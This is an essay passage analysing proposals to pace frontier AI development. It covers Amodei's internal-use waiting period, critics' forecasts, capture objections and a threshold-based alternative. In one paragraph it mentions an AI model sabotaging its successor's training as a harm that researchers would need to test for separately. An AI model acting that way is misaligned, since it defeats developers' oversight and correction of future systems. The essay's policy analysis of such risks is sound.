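On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a different kind of delay. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait would restrict only internal use, so the company could sell the model in the meantime. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves with less and less human involvement.

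In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. But he thinks companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports his view that models could soon be able to build their successors without human help. It also cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's assistance.

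Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days. During that time its staff may still use the model for safety and security work (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

With the numbers in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 90 days without a warning would lower the chance of disaster only from 20% to 19.8%. A wait this short is informative only if tests can expose a danger quickly. If tests took six months on average to expose a dangerous model, the same 90 days would lower the chance to about 13%.

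Gans's argument that waiting prevents learning only partly applies, because people can still use the model for other things. But the rule forbids the use in which some harms would appear, such as a model sabotaging its successor's training. Researchers would have to look for such harms in separate experiments.

At a repair rate of 10% of the remaining flaws a month, a 14-day delay would remove only about 5% of the flaws, a 60-day delay 19%, and a 90-day delay 27%. Outside defenders could repair even this many only if the company gave them the model during the delay, which a limit on internal use does not guarantee.

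Several critics think the wait is far too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research continued with the previous model, which was almost as capable. Amodei had hoped that pacing would buy "an extra year or two". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

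Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. He says the postponement helped the company move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Although this is Anthropic's own account and the total does not show how serious the issues were, it does describe work done during a delay.

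### Capture or caution

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He had given some of his reasons in August, arguing that approval rules would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks said in September that companies were free to slow down voluntarily, and that product liability should discipline them instead of an approval regime.

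The objection that companies could capture their regulators applies least to the waiting period. A fixed wait burdens the leading company most, because that company must hold back the strongest model, and it leaves officials few decisions that a company could influence. But Amodei's plan would also let the government block training and releases, and would place outside evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's. Officials could use those powers to keep out a challenger, and evaluators who work among a company's staff might come to share its views, as Allen fears could happen in sandboxes.

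Berkowitz (*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace in September. Their agreement could mean that the danger is real or that the rules would suit established companies. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) supports regulation but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race. Fortune's columnist answers Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation. The comparison offers weak reassurance because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

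*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own. One reason is that a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Gans's result about hurrying attackers does not settle this dispute, because it concerns the liability of the bank defending itself, not that of the company that built the AI.

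The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, considers "pacing" too vague and proposes a conditional version. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If research crossed a threshold, companies would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work. This could include spreading existing AI more widely, building new applications, or making further research safer, including by strengthening society's defences. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

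This fits the economic models better than a fixed number of days does. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the right time to proceed depends on the current danger and capability rather than on a set date. Moving engineers to defence would also raise the rate of repair, which in the bank example helped slightly more than increasing the time by the same proportion.

But the thresholds require reliable measurements, and IFP acknowledges that policymakers are poorly equipped to measure or forecast automated research. It therefore recommends that Congress first require more openness from the companies and give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. If capabilities grow quickly in the meantime, a company could cross a dangerous threshold before officials have decided where to set it.
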